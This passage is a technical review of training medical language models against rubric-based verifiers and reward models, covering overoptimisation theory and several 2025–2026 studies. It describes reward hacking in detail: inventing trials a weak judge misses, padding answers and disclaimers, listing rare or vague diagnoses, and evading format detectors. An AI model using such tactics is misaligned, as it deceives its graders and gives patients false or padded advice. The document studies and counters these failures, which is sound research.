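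One published example makes this more likely. The model must select what a therapist should do when he feels hostile towards a client who reminds him of the wife he is divorcing. The starting model's explanation begins "Okay, let's see", goes back and forth between options, and misses the right one, consulting another psychologist. ClinMPO's version identifies the problem and selects the consultation. Clinicians would naturally prefer the second response, but fine-tuning on ordinary explanations could also have removed much of the hesitation.

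Training sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one. In those cases, the average score for clinical content fell by 1.88 points, while clarity rose by 0.38 and organisation by 0.25. The better writing could make the wrong answers more convincing.

The same ratings were used to check ClinRM. When both ClinRM and the clinicians preferred one explanation over the other, they agreed in 71.7% of cases on clinical content, 100% on clarity and 97.2% on organisation. But the clinicians usually preferred the trained model, so a rule that always chose it would agree with them almost as often: about 69%, 96% and 95% of the time, going by the table above.

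The agreement on clinical content also covers only 205 of the 521 pairs, since it excludes every pair that either side rated a tie. During training, ClinRM has to rank several answers from the same version of a model. The check doesn't show that it can do this well, because each pair contained one answer from before training and one from after.

### Baichuan's simulated consultations

Dou and colleagues used criteria on a much larger scale. A language model drafted criteria, and Baichuan's clinical experts selected and weighted the ones that suited each case. Language models then expanded this collection, and the team used it to train a rubric generator, which writes criteria for new questions during training so that experts don't have to write them.

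To check the generator, the team had GPT-4.1 compare the generated criteria with the experts' on 100 cases, and the two sets were 92.7% consistent. Two criteria counted as consistent if they assessed the same dimension. A criterion requiring the wrong diagnosis could match one requiring the right diagnosis, because both assess diagnostic accuracy.

Part of the training consisted of conversations with a simulated patient, a language model given a de-identified medical record, a personality and a social background. It is meant to reveal only what the doctor asks about. As the conversation develops, the generator writes criteria for the next reply. For example, if the patient mentions chest pain, the new criteria can require asking whether the pain spreads to the arm.

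Training with rubrics led Baichuan-M2 to cover everything, which made its answers long. The team added a bonus of 4 / √L for an answer of L tokens, so shortening an answer from 1,600 tokens to 400 raises the bonus from 0.1 to 0.2. An answer gets the bonus only if its group of answers is good enough and it scores well within that group. The formula and explanation in the Baichuan-M2 report leave it unclear whether the answer must score in the top fifth or the top four-fifths of its group.

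Baichuan-M2 scored 60.1% on HealthBench, but it is hard to tell how much the criteria contributed. The model started as Qwen2.5-32B and, besides rubric training, went through training on medical texts, fine-tuning on 2 million examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with fixed answers. The team plots HealthBench scores rising during rubric training, but does not compare the finished model with one trained with a simpler reward at that stage.

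Medical experts also compared Baichuan-M2 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred Baichuan-M2 in 67% of evaluations for communication, 43% for diagnosis and 34% for safety. The remaining evaluations include ties, so Baichuan-M2 can still be ahead with 34%. The report attributes part of Baichuan-M2's advantage to closer alignment with Chinese guidelines. It doesn't mention whether the experts knew which model wrote each answer.

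*Baichuan-M3* made the simulated patients more passive because talkative ones had made training unstable. It also added a second verifier to check facts, since rubric scores can rise while quality falls. This verifier splits each answer into separate claims, searches medical sources for evidence, and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

A single round of training can produce thousands of claims, so the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with similar embeddings. Reusing verdicts cut outside searches by about 85%. But claims that differ only in a number can have similar embeddings, as with the transfusion thresholds of 7 and 9, so the system may apply the verdict on one dose to another. The team acknowledges this problem and adds a step to reduce such noise in the reward.

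### How independent the tests were

| | ClinAlign | Health-SCORE | ClinMPO | Baichuan-M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert input | 111 physicians, 632 hours | Reuses HealthBench physicians' criteria | Five psychiatrists' criteria and a review of 1,857 examples | Experts selected and weighted criteria; hours not stated |
| Verifier in training | Qwen3-32B as judge, one rubric per question | Prompted judge, relevant criteria from a list of 29 | ClinRM, with the correct option | Prompted judge, generated criteria |
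| Training method | GRPO | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | Several stages, including GRPO |
| Gain over starting model | 12.3 points (4B) and 12.7 points (30B) on HealthBench | Plotted only | 5.6 points (4B) and 4.1 points (8B) on exam questions | Not isolated |
| Gain over a simpler method | 4.1 points on HealthBench from physicians' revisions (4B) | Ahead of three simpler rewards | 1.8 points (4B) and 1.3 points (8B) over plain GRPO | Not tested |
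| Main test | Similar kind of rubric, different judge | Criteria from the same source, and CSEDB | Correct option | Similar kind of rubric |
| Blind comparison by clinicians | None in the main results | None | Yes, with the starting model only | Experts compared 57 cases; blinding not mentioned |

HealthBench is a fair test in one important respect, because its physicians wrote their criteria without reference to these models. Lyu and colleagues also trained on questions from outside HealthBench in their main experiments. A model that had only memorised its training rubrics would therefore gain little. But in both training and testing, a language model checks each answer against a list of items, so an answer that mentions more things has more chances to earn points.

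Gains tend to be smaller on tests that depend less on this format. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 12.7 points on HealthBench but 4.9 on medical reasoning. ClinMPO's exam score depends only on choosing the right option, and the psychiatrists' criteria raised it by less than two points over plain GRPO. The tests differ in difficulty, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they fit Lyu and colleagues' view that rubric training mainly improves helpfulness and safety, with less effect on reasoning.

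No group had clinicians blindly compare a model trained on expert criteria with one trained on a simpler reward. Lin and colleagues already have a plain GRPO model and clinicians' scores for 521 questions, so to run this comparison they would need only the plain model's answers to the same questions and another round of blind ratings.

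## What happened when models were trained against medical rubrics

Training a model on a verifier's scores almost always raises those scores. Whether the answers also improve depends partly on how far the training moves the model from its starting point. Researchers worked out much of the theory on general tasks before anyone tested it on medical rubrics.

### How far selection moves a model

The usual measure of distance between a changed model and the original is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares how likely each answer is under the two models and averages over the answers that the changed model writes:

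distance = average of ln( new probability / original probability ).

The distance is in nats, and it is 0 for identical models. Suppose a filter keeps only the 20% of a model's answers that the verifier scores highest. Each of those answers becomes five times as likely as before, so the distance is ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

Best-of-K selection is a softer filter, because the best of five answers does not always come from the top fifth. Its distance is at most

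ln K − (K − 1) / K,

which is 0.81 for K = 5 and 3.17 for K = 64. Many researchers used this formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and that the true distance can be much smaller when a model repeats itself. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers, and the distance never exceeds 0.69 however large K gets. EVAL's best-of-five selection at temperatures near 0, where the candidates are almost identical, therefore moved the model by much less than 0.81.

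### True quality rises, then falls

Tracking true quality at many distances would take an enormous number of human grades. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human graders. They defined its scores as the true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised language models against these smaller reward models.

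As the small reward model's score climbed, true quality rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the distance, the group fitted two curves:

- selection: quality = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early improvement and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. With selection, quality peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that value. The group chose the selection formula using values of K up to 1,000, then tested the formula's predictions up to 60,000.

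This table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn (K) | Distance, at most | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 6.60 | 0.92 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Results peak when K, the number of answers drawn, is about 147. Drawing 60,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than drawing five, even though the verifier's score for the selected answer keeps rising.

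Random errors in the verifier alone cannot explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the selected answer's true quality rises half as fast as its score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

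More graded data pushes the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a ceiling for a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ D, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

D is the distance, M the number of comparisons in the training data, σ the standard deviation of true quality, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once D exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further cannot raise the ceiling. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 11%, a small gain for the extra work if clinicians have to make the comparisons.

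Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best quality they could reach closely followed the predicted square root of the logarithm. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. As in the 2022 work, they used a large reward model in place of people.

### Why reinforcement learning can go much further

Best-of-K selection can make an answer at most K times as likely as before. If the original model would write a strange answer once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will return it at most 64 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each training step starts from the model that the last step produced. An answer that was once almost impossible can become the usual one.

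According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Reaching 10 nats by selection would take about 60,000 answers per question. Even choosing from 2,000 notes per conversation, as Wang and colleagues' verifier did, corresponds to at most 6.6 nats. A verifier that works well for selection may therefore never have scored the kinds of answers that training produces.

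The distances are not directly comparable, though. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required far more distance than selection for the same improvement. When they plotted true quality against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality.

To keep a model close to the original during training, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve quality at a given distance. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the penalty can fail altogether when a reward model occasionally overestimates an answer by a huge amount. Some models can then earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original. Rubric rewards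 usually lie between 0 and 1, which rules out unlimited reward, but answers can still receive a lot of credit they don't deserve.

### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts in two runs that differed only in the prompted judge that applied the rubrics. They did the same with 19,806 science prompts.

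The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model much more expensive to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers only for evaluation, not to provide rewards. On answers from the untrained model, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92.1%.

The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, by contrast, but most of the groups that trained on rubrics also used language models to draft or expand their rubrics.

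### How a missed fabrication raises the score

As in *Baichuan-M3*, the reward is the weight of desirable criteria met and undesirable ones avoided, divided by the total weight.

All the rubric weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data were positive, so a rule against fabrication is phrased as a behavior that earns points, such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria". The verifier awards those points unless it detects a fabrication.

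Suppose a rubric for the transfusion question has these criteria (they are invented):

- gives a threshold of 7 g/dL (5 points)
- cites evidence for the threshold (3 points)
- does not fabricate evidence (4 points)

An answer that gives only the threshold earns 5 + 4 = 9 of 12 points, a reward of 0.75. If the model adds a made-up trial and the verifier accepts it, the answer earns all 12 points and a reward of 1. If the verifier detects the fabrication, the answer loses the four points for the last criterion and gains none for evidence, so its reward drops to 0.42. Inventing a trial so raises the average reward whenever the verifier misses more than 57% of such fabrications. Rewriting the last criterion as "fabricates evidence", with a weight of −4, would change none of these figures.

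### How many of the new credits were wrong

A rising reward can come from better answers, from mistakes by the verifier, or from both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training verifier accepted at the later checkpoint and had rejected at the earlier one. The exploitation rate is

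weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits.

If the new credits have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 3, the rate is 30%. Credits that only one or two panel models reject do not count, so the measure is conservative.

| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | stayed at 15–21% |
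| Science, weak verifier | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong verifier | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of training, the panel judged that nearly two-thirds of what the weak medical verifier newly rewarded was absent from the answers. The reward based on the panel's grades rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and slipped to 0.36, while the weak verifier's own reward kept rising. So training with a weak verifier helped at first, and even the final model met more of the criteria than the original.

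The strong verifier's rate of 15–21% may reflect its ordinary mistakes rather than exploitation. Before training, the model met about 29% of the rubrics by weight. The strong verifier wrongly accepted 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 3.2%, so roughly 16% of the credits it gave at that point would have been wrong. The same calculation gives 32% for the weak verifier, whose rate started near that level and then rose by two-thirds. These estimates are rough because they mix weighted and unweighted figures.

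The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts' labels for about 3,200 criteria, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The three panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong verifier 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel models did, so some of its supposed errors may be the panel's. The weak verifier was only about four points behind, yet training against it went much worse. But the experts had labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, and the graders could differ more on answers shaped by reinforcement learning.

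The group did only one training run in each main setting, so chance could explain some of the differences between settings. The rise under the weak medical verifier still looks reliable, because it appeared again when the group trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, and was about 25 percentage points each time.

### HealthBench scores peaked early under the weak verifier

The group also tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The scores are in per cent.

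| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the model lost 25% of its gain, but by their own figures it lost 1.5 of 7.8 points, or 19%. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed the decline and kept the final model.

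The fall is small compared with the rise in the exploitation rate. Wrong credit mostly wasted training effort here and did limited damage to what the model had already learned. The fall is also milder than the sharp declines in some of the 2022 curves, although a HealthBench score doesn't capture everything either.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

To find out why the verifiers wrongly gave credit, the group collected 53,447 cases across all four runs where the whole panel rejected credit that a verifier had given. GPT-5.4 described the error in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The shares in this table are the group's, and the medical examples are invented.

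| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises stopping ibuprofen and testing for *Helicobacter pylori* | "Stop taking ibuprofen." |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that patients with heart disease need a higher transfusion threshold | "Adjust transfusion to the patient's condition." |
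| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Recommends a high-dose proton pump inhibitor after endoscopic treatment | "Give famotidine to reduce stomach acid." |

Each of these answers could matter to a patient. The bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers, so the bleeding may return if a doctor never tests for it. Famotidine also reduces stomach acid, but it belongs to a weaker class of drugs.

Clearer instructions might not be enough to prevent the most common error. The verifiers accepted partial answers to compound criteria, even though their prompt already included an instruction to reject a compound criterion if any part of it was missing. Splitting such criteria into separate items would prevent this error but make the rubrics longer.

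The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of wrong credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. These proportions also barely changed during training. The model apparently came to write more answers of the kinds the verifier had always wrongly credited, rather than new kinds.

### An accurate verifier and an incomplete rubric

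A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer. Suppose a rubric for a patient with a bleeding ulcer lists five facts about transfusion, endoscopy and acid-suppressing drugs. An answer that states all five but adds that the patient can go back to ibuprofen tomorrow still gets full marks if no criterion covers that advice.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments covered the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not any mismatch between those labels and what people really want.

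Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the model trained with the strong medical verifier. When the three panel models graded with the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. The panel models then compared the same answers without the rubrics, in both orders, rating each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

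| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes, but the trained model's answers had also grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The German study of judges found signs that one of them favoured longer texts, and such a bias would have helped the trained model.

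But the judges' instructions also favored the original. Judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. A judge with more neutral instructions might have preferred the original less often than 78.4% of the time. Many clinicians would agree with the standard in the instructions, but no clinicians compared the two sets of answers.

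The judges scored correctness by counting mistakes, giving a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four. An answer that makes three times as many claims will usually contain more mistakes even if each claim is as reliable as before. Among the answers that the group checked claim by claim, those that met more of the criteria rewarding content tended to have more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). Training may not have made the model's individual claims less reliable, but a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements.

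The last column of the table is relevant to the gains that other groups have reported. On HealthBench prompts, training raised this model's HealthBench score from 21.2% to 30.8%, but judges without the rubric rated its answers slightly worse overall. A higher HealthBench score is therefore not enough to show that answers have improved. The models from Baichuan and from Lyu and colleagues did not necessarily get worse, because their rubrics and training were different, and Baichuan's reward for short answers addresses the most obvious problem.

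Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the effects were milder on HealthBench because its rubrics are better balanced. That cannot explain the smaller drop in these ratings, because the judges saw no rubric and the model was trained only on RubricHub's rubrics. The type of prompt is a more likely reason, since answers to HealthBench prompts grew to about 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times for the group's own prompts.

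### What the rubrics paid for

In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that reward an answer for being correct or for avoiding something carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither class. The last two columns show the share of each type, by weight, that the answers satisfied before and after training with the strong verifier.

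| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

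With these weights, an answer gains 9 points out of 100 if it meets another tenth of the criteria for what to include, and loses 3.6 if it fails every criterion about errors. An answer with quite a few false statements can therefore still score higher if it also includes enough of the right content.

Safety disclaimers increased the most. After training, the model advised people to see a healthcare provider far more often, but the judges' safety rating fell slightly. That advice fits almost any medical answer, so the model can easily earn points by adding it without addressing the patient's particular risks.

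The imbalance is partly inherent in rubrics. Someone writing criteria for a question about a bleeding ulcer can list what a good answer should mention, but cannot foresee every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. HealthBench's physicians had the same difficulty, and 76.1% of the weight in their rubrics goes to criteria that reward including information.

This weighting could plausibly have caused the long answers, but Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence is only correlational. They compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), whereas meeting the criteria for avoiding things had no relation to length. But length and inclusion both rose during training, so they would correlate in this analysis even if neither affected the other. A proper test would be to train one model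 with the original weights and another with heavier penalties for errors.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) comes closer to such a test by comparing two kinds of scoring for training models on open-ended medical questions. One gave each criterion a yes or a no, and the other could also subtract credit for incorrect content. Yes-or-no scoring produced a higher training reward (about 0.79 versus 0.75) but a lower average on medical tests (49.3 versus 51.5). The rewards are on different scales, so comparing them means little. The test results support the view that a reward should penalize false content, though the difference is only about two points.

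### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, needs no verifier.

At each checkpoint, the model being trained writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how likely the model finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

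gap = average of [ ln p(answer | question) − ln p(answer | question and rubric) ],

where each logarithm is an average per token. If the averages are −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap of 0 would mean that the model writes as if it had the rubric in front of it even when it doesn't.

The method works because the model could already satisfy most of the criteria when told what they were. The panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the medical rubrics in its instructions and 0.25 without them. Useful training teaches the model to write such answers without seeing the rubrics, which narrows the gap. If answers get credit they don't deserve, the model learns something else and the gap stops narrowing.

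Within each run, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak verifiers, the gap peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The gap also worked as a signal for the two larger Qwen models. Using it to decide when to stop training had a modest benefit. With the weak medical verifier, stopping when the verifier's reward was highest lost between 0.45% and 1.81% in panel reward, depending on model size, while stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13%.

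The gap doesn't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how thoroughly the model has learned the rubric it was given. With the strong medical verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the last checkpoint, but judges without a rubric rated that checkpoint's answers a full point below the original model's.

### Reward models and embedding scores as training targets

No comparable experiment seems to exist for the two kinds of scorer in EVAL. Such an experiment would train a model to score highly on a reward model built from clinicians' grades, or to give answers closer to experts' answers, while independent graders tracked the quality of its free-text medical answers throughout training. Lin and colleagues came closest with their psychiatric reward model, but their clinicians saw answers only from before and after training, so they would have missed any peak in quality in between.

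Some groups have used embedding similarity as part of a reward. In *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward for open-ended questions combined BERTScore with two measures of shared words. The reference answers averaged only about five tokens, and a method that works on answers that short may not work on a paragraph of advice.

Radiology offers a better comparison because the texts are longer. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares different rewards for training the same model to write chest X-ray reports. Training on BERTScore improved every automatic measure of quality, although one of these gains may have come from longer reports. Training on RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings named in two reports and the relations between those findings, improved only that score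 and made the reports very short.

*REVA-PO* (2026) also includes an example in which an incoherent report stuffed with common medical keywords gets a higher RadGraph-F1 score than a more useful one. BERTScore did better as a reward in the 2025 comparison, but all the measures there were automatic, so radiologists would have to read the reports to establish that they had improved.

Models can also copy the style of experts' answers without matching their accuracy. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) examines models that answer questions about medical images. Developers often train these models to prefer an expert's reference answer, which is usually shorter, to their own. The trained model learned to match the length of the reference answers and became better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy did not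 improve. EVAL's reference answers are also very short, so a model trained to move closer to them could likewise learn to write shorter answers without becoming more accurate.

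## Exploits in exam and diagnosis training, and attempts to stop them

Even on multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key, a model can earn the reward without doing the reasoning that the training was meant to encourage.

### Right letters without reasoning

In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 MedQA questions. They instructed the models to put their reasoning in one marked section and the letter of their chosen answer in another.

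An earlier study of similar training had found two exploits. In the first, the model puts the answer where the reasoning should be. For a man with itchy, watery eyes, the whole reasoning section was one sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment. In the second, the model writes its reasoning outside the marked section. To discourage both, the researchers used the reward

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × format penalty.

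The correctness score is 1 for the right letter in the right format, 0 for a wrong letter in the right format, and −1 for a wrong letter in the wrong format. The published definition doesn't give a score for the right letter in the wrong format, which an exploit can produce.

The answer penalty uses embeddings from a Sentence Transformer to compare the reasoning section with phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. The format penalty is a fixed amount that applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

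If a response has the right letter but its reasoning section has a similarity of 0.7 to one of the phrases, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. A wrong letter gets the same 0.35 penalty, so skipping the reasoning would increase the average reward only if it raised accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. That is a strong deterrent if the detector works. But one embedding covers the whole section, so a model could state the answer in the first line and add enough padding to bring the similarity below the threshold.

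### Fewer violations, according to the same detectors

The comparison models were fine-tuned without the two penalties. The researchers tested all models on 200 MedQA questions and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark they had not used in training.

| Model and test | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
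| Qwen, MedQA | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, MedQA | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

With 200 questions per test, only the two drops in Qwen's violation rate are clearly larger than chance would produce. The original Llama model broke the rules in 3% of its MedQA responses, so the penalties could not lower that rate by much.

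Bin Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same detectors that set the penalties, so a response that evades a detector counts as compliant. In a further test with different thresholds, violations fell from 13% to 2%, but nearly all were format violations. Even without the penalties, at most 1% of responses gave the answer in place of reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the answer penalty stops this more serious exploit.

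Two prompted judges, GPT-4o and Google's MedGemma, also scored responses to 50 questions, but their format scores were almost unrelated. MedGemma rated one response as compliant with the format even though it gave the answer letter before any reasoning. That response also attributed the patient's symptoms to salicylate poisoning, although the salicylate level given in the question was normal.

For the human check, 15 people with college-level education but no clinical expertise each compared ten pairs of responses. They preferred the trained Llama model in 74 of the 150 comparisons and the original in 25. They liked both responses in 35 and neither in 16. The article claims a preference of more than five to one, but these counts give about three to one. The participants mainly judged format and did not see responses from the fine-tuned model without penalties, so their preference could come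 from the fine-tuning alone.

### Rare diseases and vague diagnoses

Open-ended diagnosis gives a model more ways to exploit the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 959 pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists up to ten possible diagnoses and requests further tests. It gives a final diagnosis after it receives the results.

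A larger Qwen model, acting as a prompted judge, looks for the true diagnosis in the list. If the list has n entries and the true diagnosis is at position i, the reward is

exp(−i/τ) / [exp(−1/τ) + exp(−2/τ) + … + exp(−n/τ)].

The constant τ is 0.8 for the first list and 1.5 for cases with test results. In a list of five with τ = 0.8, the true diagnosis scores 0.71 in first place, 0.20 in second and 0.06 in third. A useful request for tests adds 0.1.

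During training, models began to add rare diseases to their diagnosis lists in every case, because those diseases were occasionally right. The reward formula barely penalizes this, since extending a list from five entries to ten lowers the reward for a correct first entry by only about 0.001. A correct rare disease in sixth place also earns only 0.001, but if the other responses earn nothing, GRPO can magnify that difference, as with the similarity term in RSIMed.

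Models also learned to give diagnoses so broad that they matched many diseases. A judge might accept "vascular tumour" for several conditions, although a doctor would need to know which one to treat.

### Checking for contradictions and vagueness

Hua and colleagues added two checks to the judge's instructions. The first is for entries that clearly contradict the true diagnosis or name a disease that doesn't exist. Their example of a contradiction is testicular cancer when the true diagnosis is ovarian cancer.

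The second check uses the diseases the doctors considered in the original case report (the differential diagnoses). Most of them are wrong for this patient but easy to confuse with the true diagnosis. If an entry in the response matches most of these diseases, it is too vague to count. When either check finds a problem, the response gets no reward for its diagnoses and loses 0.3.

One test case is a 96-year-old woman with an eyelid lump caused by Kaposi sarcoma, a tumour that forms blood-filled spaces. Suppose the case report listed Kaposi sarcoma, angiosarcoma, haemangioma and melanoma (this list is invented).

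| Entry in the model's list | Diseases it matches in the report | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Kaposi sarcoma | 1 of 4 | Accept it as correct |
| Vascular tumour | 3 of 4 | Reject it as vague and apply the penalty |
| Prostate cancer | 0 of 4 | Treat it as an ordinary wrong entry |

If "vascular tumour" comes first in a list of five, the checks lower its reward from 0.71 to −0.3, not counting any reward for requesting tests. But they miss prostate cancer, which is impossible in this patient because she is a woman. The judge is given the true diagnosis, the doctors' list and the model's list, but not the case notes. The true diagnosis, Kaposi sarcoma, occurs in both sexes, so nothing in the judge's input shows that the patient is a woman.

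The contradiction check also allows a rare disease that is merely unlikely. The vagueness check depends on the doctors' list, which only 384 of the 959 training cases had.

The trained model's published response to this case still looks padded. Eight of its ten entries begin with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is benign. Kaposi sarcoma is not on the list. The model requested PCR and FISH, two general laboratory techniques, without specifying what to test for. A language model that knew the true diagnosis supplied the results, which were positive for the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma. The trained model then gave the right final diagnosis, although its request contributed little to it.

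### The ablation left both checks in place

An ablation changes or removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Hua and colleagues compared four versions of the ranking reward.

| Reward for the true diagnosis | Found in first list | Correct final diagnosis | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any position | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| Ranked, τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
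| Ranked, τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| Ranked, τ = 0.8 then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

With the simplest reward, the model listed nearly ten diagnoses, the maximum allowed. The ranked rewards shortened the lists, which suggests less padding, but the model could still end every list with the same rare disease.

The group did not report a version without the two checks, or how often either exploit occurred before and after adding them, so the checks' effect is unknown. The judges used for the accuracy figures also had no vagueness check and were instructed to accept a close approximation to the true diagnosis. A human expert who graded 50 cases found the true diagnosis in 68% of the first lists, close to the judges' 64.8% on the full set, so it is less likely that vague entries greatly inflated the result.

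### Shorter answers did not restore quality

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests several countermeasures under the same conditions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with an earlier Qwen model, and scored the results on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A prompted judge applied both sets.

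| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary reward, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole rubric scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

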